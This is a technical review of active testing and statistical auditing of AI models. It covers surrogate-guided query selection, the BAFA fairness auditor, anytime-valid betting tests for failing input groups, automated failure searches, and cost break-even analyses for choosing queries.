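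A stronger surrogate can also fail. When the 70-billion-parameter model was its own surrogate on film reviews, the squared error after 400 labels was more than three times that of random selection. Berrada and colleagues traced the problem to wrong labels. Of the 45 reviews on which the model's loss was highest, 75% were labeled incorrectly. A capable surrogate predicts a low loss for such reviews, so they are unlikely to be selected but get a large weight if they are. Removing the reviews with the highest losses solved the problem.

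With these crude surrogates, filling in did much worse than weighting in all but one case, whereas it did better for image classifiers. The surrogates probably explain the difference, since those for the image classifiers were trained on tens of thousands of examples. Weighting is therefore safer when the surrogate is crude.

Berrada and colleagues also tested the situation many outside auditors face, where the correct answers are known and queries to the model are the main expense. They selected inputs by the surrogate's loss on the known answer, which requires no queries to the tested model. This beat random selection on three of four data sets and roughly matched it on the fourth.

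In most of these tests, the model chooses from a short list of labels. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends active testing to tasks where the model writes its answer, and reports results on Qwen and GPT models close to those of the ideal allocation.

### From averages to gaps between groups

A difference in approval rates is one average minus another, so its precision depends heavily on how many queries go to the smaller group. Suppose women make up a tenth of the pool and the approval rate is near 50% for both sexes. If the auditor samples men and women in proportion to their numbers, she needs about 6,900 queries to get a standard error of two percentage points. If she samples equal numbers of men and women, she needs 2,500, and she doesn't have to use a surrogate or earlier answers to choose them.

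Active learning can reduce the number of queries further by ruling out models. Suppose the credit model has a single income threshold, and bisection has narrowed it to between 40,625 and 42,188. Half of the women and 40% of the men earn less than 40,625, and another 6% of women and 2% of men have incomes spread evenly within the interval. If the threshold is at the bottom of the interval, the model refuses 50% of women and 40% of men, a gap of 10 points. If it is at the top, the rates are 56% and 42%, a gap of 14 points. After six queries, the auditor can report a gap of 12 points, plus or minus two, without knowing the threshold exactly.

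Yan and Zhang (2022) founded the theory of this kind of audit in *Active Fairness Auditing*. They studied *demographic parity*, which requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups, and found an optimal deterministic algorithm and a randomised one that matches it. They also introduced *manipulation-proofness*, which an audit has if every model that fits the recorded answers has nearly the same gap. The owner then cannot change the gap much after the audit without changing an audited answer.

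This does not help if the provider already answers dishonestly during the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) analyses how far a provider can manipulate an ordinary black-box audit of demographic parity. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that even with an honest provider, the number of queries has to grow with the complexity of the class of comparisons the auditor considers, however the auditor chooses the queries.

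### BAFA

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) adapts Yan and Zhang's approach to language models. Its method, the Bounded Active Fairness Auditor (BAFA), measures how well a model ranks inputs from different groups. The *AUC* of a toxicity classifier is the probability that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. If the AUC is 0.90 for comments about one group and 0.76 for comments about another, the gap is 0.14.

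The auditor needs a pool of texts with known labels and groups. Only the black box's scores are missing, and BAFA obtains them as follows:

1. Query one text from each combination of group and label.
2. Train two surrogates that match every score so far to within 0.01. Train one of them to have the highest possible gap and the other to have the lowest.
3. Take the midpoint of the two gaps as the estimate and half the distance between them as the uncertainty.
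4. Score a random selection of 1,000 unqueried texts by how much the two surrogates' outputs differ.
5. Multiply each score by a weight that favours under-represented combinations of group and label, and query the 16 texts with the highest products.
6. Retrain both surrogates and repeat.

The surrogates are copies of BERT, a small language model with 110 million parameters. Training uses a smooth approximation to AUC because AUC itself changes in jumps when two texts swap places in the ranking.

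BAFA trains its two surrogates to differ on the gap itself, so their disagreement is a better guide than that of an ordinary committee, whose members may differ on inputs that have no effect on the gap. Yan and Zhang's selection procedure requires a surrogate that imitates the black box well, which took 500 to 750 queries in Hartmann and colleagues' tests. BAFA uses its surrogates only to rank candidate inputs, and a rough imitation can be enough for that.

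The weight in the fifth step is

1 + α(min(*c*, *p*<sub>pool</sub>/*p*<sub>queried</sub>) − 1)

where *p*<sub>pool</sub> and *p*<sub>queried</sub> are the shares of that combination in the pool and among the queries so far, *c* is a cap, and α controls the strength of the correction. If toxic comments about one group make up 10% of the pool but 5% of the queries, the ratio is 2. With α at 2, the value in the experiments, the weight is 3. A combination that has twice its proper share gets a weight of zero.

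This is a form of density weighting applied to groups. It changes which texts BAFA queries but not how the estimate is calculated, so it does not correct the estimate as inverse-probability weights would. BAFA could not use those weights because it always picks the highest-scoring texts rather than sampling at random. It calculates its estimate from surrogates that fill in the missing scores.

### Results on two black boxes

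Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on two pools of about 50,000 texts. The first came from CivilComments, a collection of comments on news sites. The black box was a BERT-type classifier they had deliberately trained on wrong labels for comments about marginalised groups, which produced a gap of about 0.14. The second was Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies. The black box was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, released in April 2025, which had to recognise professors. The gap between men and women was about 0.02 to 0.045.

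The table shows how many queries each method took before its average error over 20 runs fell below 0.02, with 95% ranges in brackets.

| Method | CivilComments | Bias in Bios |
|---|---|---|
| BAFA | 144 (98–190) | 340 (248–432) |
| BAFA's estimator with passive queries | 457 (320–594) | 512 (380–644) |
| Stratified sampling | 5,956 (1,268–7,652) | 1,748 (564–3,060) |
| Power sampling | 8,436 (7,876–8,836) | 5,396 (516–5,988) |

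BAFA needed 41 times fewer queries than stratified sampling on CivilComments and 5 times fewer on Bias in Bios. The method in the second row uses the same pair of surrogates as BAFA but draws its queries by stratified sampling. Changing only the estimator reduced the number of queries 13-fold on CivilComments and 3.4-fold on Bias in Bios. Choosing the queries reduced it by a further 3.2-fold and 1.5-fold, respectively. Most of the reduction therefore comes from using the surrogates to fill in missing scores. On Bias in Bios, the ranges for chosen and passive queries overlap, so the 1.5-fold reduction is uncertain.

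The wide ranges for stratified sampling make the 41-fold figure uncertain too. Comparing opposite ends of the two ranges gives ratios from 7 to 78. The baseline was also weaker than it had to be, because it sampled each combination of group and label in proportion to its size. AUC compares positive with negative examples, so an auditor who already knows the labels can query equal numbers of both without biasing the result. If a tenth of the comments are toxic, the formula that Hartmann and colleagues use to bound the error of passive sampling gives about the same bound for 100 queries split equally as for 280 split in proportion. They did not test an equal split.

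*Power sampling* favours texts on which the black box is least certain, selecting each with probability proportional to a power of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the black box's score. At this tolerance it did worse than stratified sampling on both pools, probably because of the same bias as in the credit example. Hartmann and colleagues calculated the AUC from the selected texts without weights, and borderline texts are harder to rank than typical ones. Power sampling also requires the black box's score for every candidate, so as described it would not save queries in a real audit.

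A second version of BAFA adds Bayesian optimisation, which learns from earlier rounds which kinds of text narrowed the interval most. It needed 256 queries on CivilComments and 356 on Bias in Bios, so the simpler rule was at least as good in terms of query count.

### Small gaps and unreliable intervals

On Bias in Bios, BAFA did worse than the passive methods for the first 100 to 120 queries. After 100 queries, its average error was 0.098, at least twice the size of the gap being measured, while stratified sampling's was 0.058. By 250 queries, BAFA's error had fallen to 0.022, compared with 0.043 for stratified sampling.

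A tolerance of 0.02 is also loose for a gap this small. If the true gap is 0.03, an estimate within the tolerance could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.05. Hartmann and colleagues also report results for a tolerance of 0.05, which an auditor would have met by reporting a gap of zero without sending any queries. BAFA took 148 queries to reach that tolerance, and stratified sampling took 212.

The table shows how many queries it took for the average error to fall below 0.02, which Hartmann and colleagues could check because they knew the true gap. A real auditor has to use the width of BAFA's interval to decide when to stop. On CivilComments the interval contained the true gap 95% of the time, or nearly always with Bayesian optimisation. On Bias in Bios it did so only 33% of the time, or 37% with Bayesian optimisation. The average miss there was about 0.01, which is less than the tolerance but between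 a fifth and a half of the true gap. A wide interval was also a much less reliable sign of a large error than on CivilComments.

Hartmann and colleagues attribute the poor coverage to the mismatch between BERT and GPT-4.1-mini, and advise auditors not to treat such intervals as guarantees. The interval includes only gaps that a BERT model can produce while matching the observed scores, so it may not contain the real gap.

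The intervals may also be too narrow. A network with 110 million parameters can match a few hundred scores and still give almost any score to the other texts, so the true range of possible gaps should be very wide. The intervals are narrow partly because training stops after a few passes. In one set of tests with Bayesian optimisation, the final width was 0.009 with eight passes per round and 0.139 with ten, with the other settings unchanged. The number of passes should have little effect on an interval that reflects only what the answers rule out.

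The choice of surrogate mattered less. Over three runs, BERT and two related models, one of them much smaller, reached similar errors. Larger surrogates closer in design to GPT-4.1-mini might produce better intervals, but Hartmann and colleagues did not test any, and each BAFA audit already takes hours of computing.

An auditor could check BAFA's estimate with a separate stratified sample, which does not depend on the surrogates. On Bias in Bios, stratified sampling needed about 1,750 queries to reach an error of 0.02, so a check as precise as BAFA's estimate would cancel out all the queries BAFA saved.

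## Can chosen queries establish that a model fails on some group of inputs?

An auditor who wants to know whether a model fails badly for any group can answer yes after finding one such group, so the most useful queries are those likely to expose one. The auditor does not need an accurate estimate of the average or gap.

Suppose an expert grades the credit model's decisions, and the auditor counts a group as failing if more than 15% of its decisions are wrong. A surrogate fitted to the grades so far gives these estimates, where the upper bound is the estimate plus two standard deviations.

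| Group | Estimated failure rate | Standard deviation | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 12% | 1 point | 14% |
| Self-employed | 10% | 4 points | 18% |
| Retired | 2% | 6 points | 14% |

Uncertainty sampling selects retired applicants because their estimated failure rate has the largest standard deviation, although its upper bound is acceptable. Under a highest-estimate rule, the auditor would query salaried applicants, whose rate is already known to be just under the limit. An *upper-confidence-bound* rule ranks groups by the last column and selects self-employed applicants, the only group whose failure rate could plausibly exceed 15%.

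### A pass takes more queries than a failure

To conclude that the model fails, the auditor needs strong evidence about one group. To conclude that it does not, she has to clear every group. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, calculated how much this matters. For a group with failure rate *p* and a permitted rate *t*, let

*d* = *p* ln(*p*/*t*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *t*))

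If the worst group fails, any method with a 5% risk of a wrong verdict needs at least 2.65/*d* queries on average, where *d* is the value for that group. If no group fails, the minimum is the sum of 2.65/*d* over all the groups. For example, suppose there are ten groups and the limit on the failure rate is 15%. The minimum is about 14 queries if the worst group has a failure rate of 40%, and about 520 if all ten groups have a rate of 5%.

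The best rule for choosing queries also depends on whether any group fails. Kaufmann and colleagues show that always querying the group with the worst plausible performance, as in the table, is optimal when every group passes, but sends too many queries to the other groups when one fails. Thompson sampling is instead inefficient when every group passes. Their rule, *Murphy sampling*, draws a plausible failure rate for each group from the current estimates, redraws until at least one group is failing, and queries the group with the highest rate. They prove that it approaches the best allocation of queries in both cases.

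*A Bad Arm Existence Checking Problem* (Tabata, Nakamura and colleagues, 2019) uses the same asymmetry in its stopping rule. The method requires stronger evidence to declare that a group fails than to clear it, because a false alarm about any one group is enough to reject a good model.

### Why ordinary significance tests break down

A standard significance test limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if the auditor fixes the cases and their number in advance, but an adaptive auditor fixes neither. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that if she calculates a p-value after every query and stops once it falls below 0.05, then in typical situations she is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

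Testing several groups makes a false finding more likely. If 20 groups all fail at exactly the permitted rate and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to exceed it. The standard remedy, according to *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026), is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of groups. This requires a list of groups in advance, but an adaptive auditor may think of new ones as the answers come in.

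### Betting against suspected groups

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, avoid both problems by treating the audit as a series of bets. They test the hypothesis that every group containing at least a share ε of all inputs has an average score of at least *q*. With answers graded right or wrong, the score is the group's accuracy. The simplest version works as follows:

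1. Start with evidence of 1.
2. Use all the earlier answers to choose a suspect group that contains at least a share ε of inputs.
3. Draw an input at random from that group, query the model and grade the answer.
4. Calculate how probable that grade would be if the group's accuracy were *q* − δ, divide this by its probability if the accuracy were *q*, and multiply the evidence by the result.
5. Report a failure if the evidence has reached 1/α, where α is the accepted risk of a false alarm. Otherwise, return to step 2.

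Suppose *q* is 85%, the auditor bets on an accuracy of 60%, and α is 5%. She then needs the evidence to reach 1/0.05, or 20. Each right answer multiplies the evidence by 0.60/0.85, or 0.71, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.40/0.15, or 2.67.

| Query | Group | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retired | right | 0.71 |
| 2 | Self-employed | wrong | 1.88 |
| 3 | Salaried | right | 1.33 |
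| 4 | Self-employed | wrong | 3.54 |
| 5 | Self-employed | wrong | 9.45 |
| 6 | Self-employed | right | 6.67 |
| 7 | Self-employed | right | 4.71 |
| 8 | Self-employed | wrong | 12.55 |
| 9 | Self-employed | right | 8.86 |
| 10 | Self-employed | wrong | 23.63 |

The evidence passes 20 at the tenth query, and the auditor can stop.

If a group's accuracy is exactly 85%, the average multiplier is 0.85 × 0.71 + 0.15 × 2.67 = 1, and at any higher accuracy it is less than 1. So when every group passes, the auditor cannot get a favourable bet by choosing which group to query, whatever she has learned from earlier answers. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) compares this kind of evidence to the winnings of a gambler who starts with one unit in a fair game and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning it into 20. This limit covers the whole sequence of bets, so the auditor can check the evidence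 after every query and stop whenever she likes.

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) used such tests to monitor group fairness. In *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan (2026) prove that the false-alarm guarantee still holds when the auditor chooses adaptively among a fixed set of data sources. They also give a rule for choosing the source, similar to an upper confidence bound. With this rule, evidence grows as fast in the long run as if the auditor had known from the start which source was most informative.

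### Choosing the size of the bet

A valid test can still miss a failure if the auditor bets on the wrong accuracy. In the example, a group with a true accuracy of 60% typically takes about 16 queries to produce evidence of 20. A group with an accuracy of 75% also fails the 85% standard, but the evidence tends to shrink by about 1.6% per query because the auditor bet on a much lower accuracy. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, simulated an extreme case with a coin that landed heads 55% of the time. They tested whether the coin was fair by betting on 80% heads, and the evidence did not reach 20 in any of 500 runs of 300 tosses.

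Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to estimate the accuracy to bet on from earlier answers, which must not include the answer the auditor is about to bet on. When Polson and colleagues tossed a fair coin up to 500 times and checked after every toss, a proper bet gave a false alarm in 4.2% of runs, compared with 22.5% for a ratio fitted to the same tosses it was used to test.

An auditor may also lose many early bets while still learning where the model is weak. Zhou and colleagues therefore divide the initial stake among bets that start at different times, so that early losses affect only part of it.

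### What a reported failure means

The hypothesis covers every group above the minimum size, including groups nobody would think to name. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same input and is wrong on 1% of inputs. Those inputs and another 4% that it gets right make up a group with 5% of all inputs, on which the model is 80% accurate. The hypothesis, taken literally, is therefore false for this model even before the audit.

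The bets support a more useful conclusion because the auditor chooses which groups to bet against. By the same argument as before, there is at most a 5% chance that the evidence reaches 20 before she has bet against any group on which the model fails.

The evidence combines all the bets, so it does not identify the failing group. In the example, the self-employed applicants alone give evidence of 47. But the auditor could have picked any of the three groups after seeing the results, so a Bonferroni correction raises the threshold for naming one from 20 to 60. She would need a few more queries to show that the model fails on self-employed applicants in particular.

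The auditor must also draw inputs at random from the chosen group. If she picks the hardest application she can find, a wrong decision reveals little about self-employed applicants in general. Zhou and colleagues discuss a related problem that arises when an auditor has no pool and generates the test cases. The result then applies to the population as the generator represents it, and a group that fails there may be much rarer than ε in real use.

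### What a passed audit supports

Failing to find a problem is weak evidence that there is none, so Zhou and colleagues test a second hypothesis, that the auditor will succeed. This means that from query number *m* at the latest, every group the auditor chooses will be a failing one. The model passes if the evidence against this hypothesis reaches 20.

They prove that no test can usefully reject this hypothesis before query *m*, because an auditor who has found nothing so far could still find a failing group by then. From query *m* on, the auditor bets on high accuracy. If the bet is on 95% against 85%, a right answer multiplies the evidence by 1.12 and a wrong one by 0.33. A pass therefore takes at least 27 queries from that point, even if every answer is right, whereas four wrong answers at the start of the audit are enough to report a failure.

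A model can pass the test and still fail on a group the auditor didn't test. Suppose the credit model is right on 95% of all applications but on only 40% of those from students, who make up 5% of applicants. An auditor who samples from the whole population will typically pass this model after about 60 queries, counted from query *m*. The test worked correctly, because the model is 95% accurate on the group she chose, all applicants, but she never tested students separately.

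A pass can certify the model only if the auditor's strategy eventually finds a failing group whenever one exists. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as *m* grows without limit. In a real audit *m* is finite, so a pass shows only that this auditor had not settled on failing groups by the end. They warn against claiming that a model is robust after a weak audit, and cite concerns that poorly designed tests of this kind amount to "security theater".

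When a model passes an audit, the result is more informative if the auditor has already tried the same query strategy on models with planted failures. If the strategy detects a planted failure in a group of students 90% of the time, a pass is reasonable evidence against a failure of similar size and kind.

### Simulated science questions and clinical notes

Zhou and colleagues tested their methods on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, with simulated grades instead of a real model's answers. They set *q* to 85% and ε to 5%, and lowered the accuracy on chemistry to 25–40%, 50–75% or 60–77%. Each audit could use up to 250 queries, and they repeated every setting 100 times.

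The adaptive auditor used a group of small neural networks to predict accuracy from the text of each question. It concentrated on questions with low predicted accuracy and used confidence bounds to explore when no group stood out as likely to fail. It detected failures much more often than auditors with fixed sampling plans, which frequently passed a failing model. Among the adaptive versions, the one that learned the size of its bets and divided its stake over time did best. An auditor given the failing group in advance needed only 15 to 25 queries. When no group failed, none of the methods reported a failure, and the adaptive auditors took longer to pass the model because they were better at finding its weaker areas.

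A second experiment used real output from a language-model system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human experts had checked 81 notes in 28 categories, a total of 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% by category. With *q* set at 83%, agreement was below *q* in 11 categories.

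The auditor was given only the text of the notes and the category definitions, but it learned to query more often the categories where the model was less accurate. The rank correlation between the model's accuracy on a category and how often the auditor queried it was −0.84, where −1 would be a perfect reverse ordering. Only an auditor told in advance which categories had low accuracy needed fewer queries.

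The results are encouraging, but the failures were widespread. Chemistry made up 42% of the science questions, and 39% of the clinical categories fell below the standard. The experiments don't show how many queries it would take to find a single failing group near the 5% minimum.

### Automated searches for failures

Other researchers have looked for failures without formally testing whether a model fails on a group of inputs. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025) describes a search for facts similar to those a model has already got wrong. The search found 26.7% more errors than AutoBencher, an earlier method, at a ninth of the cost per error.

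*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing benchmark questions and uses a language model to write new ones. Its search favours questions whose variations have often produced errors, with a bonus for those it has rarely explored. It alternates between new topics and small changes to earlier questions, then groups similar failures into clusters. For Llama 3.1 8B, failures on the existing benchmarks formed 4 clusters averaging 60 failures each, while ProbeLLM's formed 19 averaging 13. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the number of clusters rose from 4 to 10. For both models, the total number of clustered failures was similar to that from the benchmarks, but ProbeLLM gave a more detailed picture of the model's weaknesses. Each test question cost less than $0.10 on average.

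Llama 3.1 8B answered 71% to 90% of ProbeLLM's questions incorrectly, but this is not its error rate in ordinary use, because the search selected for errors. A cluster of failures also doesn't show how often the model fails on that type of question. To find out, an auditor could use the cluster's description to define a group, draw new questions from it at random, and run a betting-based test on the model's answers.

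*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the search rule contributes to finding unfaithful or incomplete answers from assistants that answer questions about meetings. A language model called the planner reviewed past results and chose which kinds of question to try next, guided by an upper-confidence score for each kind. The score was the failure rate for that kind of question plus √(ln *N* / *n*), where *N* is the total number of queries and *n* is the number of that kind.

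In searches of 200 questions each, 7.1% of questions exposed a failure, compared with 2.9% when random choices replaced the planner. Removing only the upper-confidence score lowered the rate to 6.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the gain therefore came from letting a language model interpret earlier results. The searches found 1,047 failures across three assistants, and all five models that Khairy and colleagues later tried also failed on 124 of those questions.

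Searches like these can also turn up mistakes by the grader. In a validation test, 85% of the answers that Khairy and colleagues' automated grader marked as failures were real failures, but that test included many deliberately poor answers. When failures are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the reported failures. If 5% of answers are bad, and a grader catches 81% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the good ones, about a third of the reported failures are false. The betting test does not correct for this, because it treats every grade as correct. An auditor should therefore have a person check at least a random sample of the grades, including answers marked as correct, before reporting that a group fails.

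## When does choosing queries cost more than it saves?

Choosing queries takes work that random sampling avoids. The investigator has to score the candidates and refit the surrogate in every round, and cannot start the next round until the answers arrive. Someone also has to build and test the software. The answers may be of little use for a later question, because the investigator chose the queries to suit the first one.

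Suppose active selection needs *n*<sub>a</sub> queries and random sampling needs *n*<sub>p</sub> for the same accuracy. Each query costs *p*, and selecting one costs *c*. The active search costs *n*<sub>a</sub>(*p* + *c*) and random sampling costs *n*<sub>p</sub>*p*, so choosing is cheaper when

*p* > *n*<sub>a</sub>*c* / (*n*<sub>p</sub> − *n*<sub>a</sub>)

Choosing queries saves money when the price of a query, *p*, is above the *break-even price*, which is the total cost of selection divided by the number of queries saved. The price has to include everything spent on getting a usable answer, including any grading. If choosing saves a fraction *s* of the queries and selecting each query costs *c*, the break-even price is *c*(1 − *s*)/*s*. A rule that halves the number of queries therefore saves money if a query costs more than its selection. A rule that saves 10% of the queries saves money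 only if a query costs more than nine times as much as its selection.

### BAFA on GPT-4.1-mini

BAFA estimates gaps between groups from two surrogates and retrains both after every batch of queries. For the biographies scored by GPT-4.1-mini, Hartmann and colleagues report an average of 17.2 seconds of GPU time per query. They give no price for that time, but *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) uses $1.50 an hour for an Nvidia A10. At that rate, selecting 340 queries costs about $2.44. Stratified sampling needed 1,748 queries to reach the same tolerance of 0.02, so BAFA saved 1,408 queries. Its GPU time therefore costs more than it saves if the price per query is below about $0.0017.

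At the looser tolerance of 0.05, BAFA needed 148 queries and stratified sampling needed 212. Selection then costs about $1.06 and saves only 64 queries, which raises the break-even price to about $0.017 per query.

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1-mini at $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.60 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. A call with 500 tokens of instructions and biography and a 200-token response would cost about $0.0005, which is below both break-even prices. A response of that length has roughly enough room for the scores on 28 occupations that Hartmann and colleagues requested. The table adds two models whose September 2025 prices appear in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), and assumes that every model would need the same number of queries.

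| Model | Price per call | BAFA, 340 queries | Stratified, 1,748 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.00013 | $2.48 | $0.23 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $0.00052 | $2.61 | $0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $0.0225 | $10.09 | $39.33 |

On these figures, stratified sampling would have been the cheaper way to audit GPT-4.1-mini, even though it takes five times as many queries. Scoring all 50,000 biographies would cost about $26 and give the exact gap in the pool. Hartmann and colleagues scored the biographies in advance and ran their simulated audits on the saved scores.

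The conclusion depends on the running time. The average of 17.2 seconds per query comes from runs of about 1,200 queries, and the first 340 may have taken less time each because there were fewer answers to fit. Hartmann and colleagues also list 30 to 45 seconds for a round of 16 queries, or two to three seconds per query. That would lower the break-even price to between $0.0002 and $0.0003 and make BAFA slightly cheaper than stratified sampling. But the 75 rounds needed for 1,200 queries would then take less than an hour, and they report four to six hours, which fits the 17.2-second average. The GPU price is also uncertain, since they used other cards (an RTX 4090, an A6000 and an A100).

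The number of queries saved can matter more than the time spent per query. On the news comments, BAFA took more than twice as long per query, at 39.6 seconds, but it saved 5,812 queries, so the break-even price was only about $0.0004.

Training BAFA's pair of surrogates on passively drawn queries is a cheaper alternative to BAFA than stratified sampling. On the biographies, this took 512 queries. An auditor could draw them all at once and train the surrogates a single time, which should take a few minutes. If one round of training gives the same accuracy as many, choosing the queries saves only 172 of them, and the break-even price rises to about $0.014.

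Training the two surrogates takes 60% to 70% of BAFA's running time. Hartmann and colleagues suggest retraining less often, starting each retraining from the previous round's surrogates, and training the two in parallel. Retraining only every fourth round would cut the total time roughly in half, though the auditor would then choose most queries with outdated surrogates.

Engineering can cost far more than computing. Hartmann and colleagues describe BAFA as a research prototype that auditors can't readily use. If adapting it takes $3,000 of an engineer's time, using it for a single audit of the biographies saves money only if each query costs more than about $2.13. If the $3,000 is spread over 100 similar audits, that break-even price falls to about $0.023.

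### Explanations of single decisions

Chugh and colleagues timed their method EAGLE and competing methods on the COMPAS data, using a 24-core processor. The table shows the average seconds per explanation.

| Method | 50 queries | 500 queries |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| US-LIME | 0.23 | 1.65 |
| EAGLE | 0.65 | 8.16 |
| BayesLIME | 1.05 | 14.56 |
| UnRAvEL | 68.42 | 102.29 |

At 500 queries, EAGLE takes about 0.016 seconds per query longer than LIME. That is a lot when the black box is a small model on the same machine. In the 8.16 seconds EAGLE takes for 500 queries, LIME could make about 36,000 at its own rate, which would reduce the random error in its coefficients more than eightfold.

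The overhead matters much less for a remote model. If EAGLE needed 30% fewer queries than LIME, it would save time whenever a query took longer than about 0.04 seconds. At $1.50 an hour for compute, the break-even price would be about $0.000016 per query, far below the price of a call to GPT-4.1-mini. The 30% is an assumption, because Chugh and colleagues measured EAGLE's query savings against BayesLIME rather than LIME.

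EAGLE was faster than BayesLIME on all six data sets, by 15% on Magic and 80% on ImageNet. The two methods' scores require almost the same arithmetic, so much of this difference probably comes from their implementations. Most of UnRAvEL's running time doesn't depend on the number of queries, since 50 queries take two thirds as long as 500.

### Agents and graders

An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs for their public leaderboard, an average of $1.84 per run. At $1.50 an hour, BAFA's 17.2 seconds cost $0.007, so a selection rule this slow would save money if it eliminated more than 0.4% of the runs.

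Newer models are not much cheaper to test. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists June 2026 prices of $715 to $935 for running each of three leading models once through the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, or $1.43 to $1.87 per task. The leaderboard's data had grown to 29,923 runs by October, but according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), many combinations of model, software and benchmark are missing because agent evaluations cost so much.

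Grading a model's output can cost more than producing it. In PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce a research paper, and another model grades the result against a detailed list of criteria. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that one attempt at a paper by OpenAI's o1 costs $400. Grading the attempt costs $66 with a small model as the judge and about $830 with o1.

Human graders are expensive too. On a general knowledge test, *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* reports that 144 chosen labels gave the same error as 200 random ones. If an expert charges $5 per label, using 56 fewer labels saves $280, so selection is worthwhile if it costs less than $1.94 per chosen label.

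Even when queries are expensive, choosing them actively does not help if it doesn't reduce the number needed. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) studied which saved responses to score when comparing language models. Skipping responses that could not affect the result reduced the squared error by 72% to 95% at a given budget. Choosing actively among the remaining responses gave between 0.94 and 1.12 times the squared error of choosing uniformly with the same surrogate. In a case like this, an evaluator is better off skipping the responses that cannot affect the result and choosing among the rest at random.

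### Why agent benchmarks are harder to shorten

Researchers have reduced the computation for HELM, a broad set of tests for language models, 100- to 200-fold while keeping nearly the same ranking. For agents, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports a reduction of only 2- to 3.5-fold, based on *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026). Ndzomga kept only the tasks with a past success rate between 30% and 70%. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the ranking of agents, but predictions of their exact scores were less reliable.

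The benchmarks in Ndzomga's study had between 45 and 307 tasks, so there was less to remove than in ordinary benchmarks, which often contain thousands of questions. One task's result also predicted another's poorly, with average correlations between 0.03 and 0.30. An agent's success also depends on its *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps, so a task that distinguished well between earlier agents may not do so for agents built on a new scaffold.

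Removing tasks does not shorten the remaining runs. To shorten them, Shi and colleagues train classifiers on past runs and stop a new run once its outcome is predictable. Across three benchmarks, stopping early removed 13% to 26% of the steps and changed agents' success rates by one or two percentage points on average.

Larger reductions are possible when many earlier runs are available. In *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026), a language model summarises the full record of each run. The method compares the new agent's summaries with those of earlier agents and combines the result with a statistical model of task difficulty. Johnson and Helm used records from 107 agents to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, leaving out agents from the same model family as the agent they were testing. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

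| Runs of the new agent | Random tasks | Chosen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.081 | 0.062 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.048 |
| 20 | 0.043 | 0.034 |

Five chosen runs were nearly as accurate as 20 random ones. At Johnson and Helm's nominal price of $2 per run, they cost $10 instead of $40. An error of 0.048, almost five percentage points, is still too large to separate closely matched agents.

The earlier runs also cost money. Ndzomga estimates that five to ten agents must complete the whole benchmark before the selection of tasks becomes reliable. On the six benchmarks with cost data, a full evaluation costs a median of about $723 per agent, and the shorter version saves about $447 of that. Public records of earlier runs remove this cost, but an evaluator who runs ten agents in full only to choose the tasks must test about 16 more on the shorter version to recover the money.

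### Waiting, batches and limits on access

Random queries can all run at the same time. Kapoor and colleagues cut their evaluations from weeks to hours by using hundreds of machines in parallel, but an adaptive search loses part of this speedup because each round of queries depends on the results of the last. A PaperBench attempt takes 12 hours, so 20 papers take 12 hours in parallel but two and a half days in five rounds of four. EAGLE can avoid the wait because the investigator can plan all its queries in advance.

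Larger batches reduce waiting and the number of times the surrogate must be refitted. In BAFA's tests, the final error averaged 0.035 with 8 queries per round, 0.016 with 16 and 0.020 with 32. The results varied so much between runs that the difference between 16 and 32 may be due to chance. Small batches should make the search more responsive, but they also let errors from repeated training accumulate, as Hartmann and colleagues note. If a round takes equally long with 16 or 32 queries, using 32 halves the selection time per query.

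The break-even formula also works with time in place of money, which is useful when a service limits the rate of queries. Selecting BAFA's 340 queries on the biographies takes 5,848 seconds and saves 1,408 queries, which is 4.2 seconds of selection per query saved. BAFA therefore finishes sooner than stratified sampling if the service accepts fewer than about 14 queries a minute. At 60 a minute, stratified sampling takes 29 minutes and BAFA takes about 1 hour 43 minutes.

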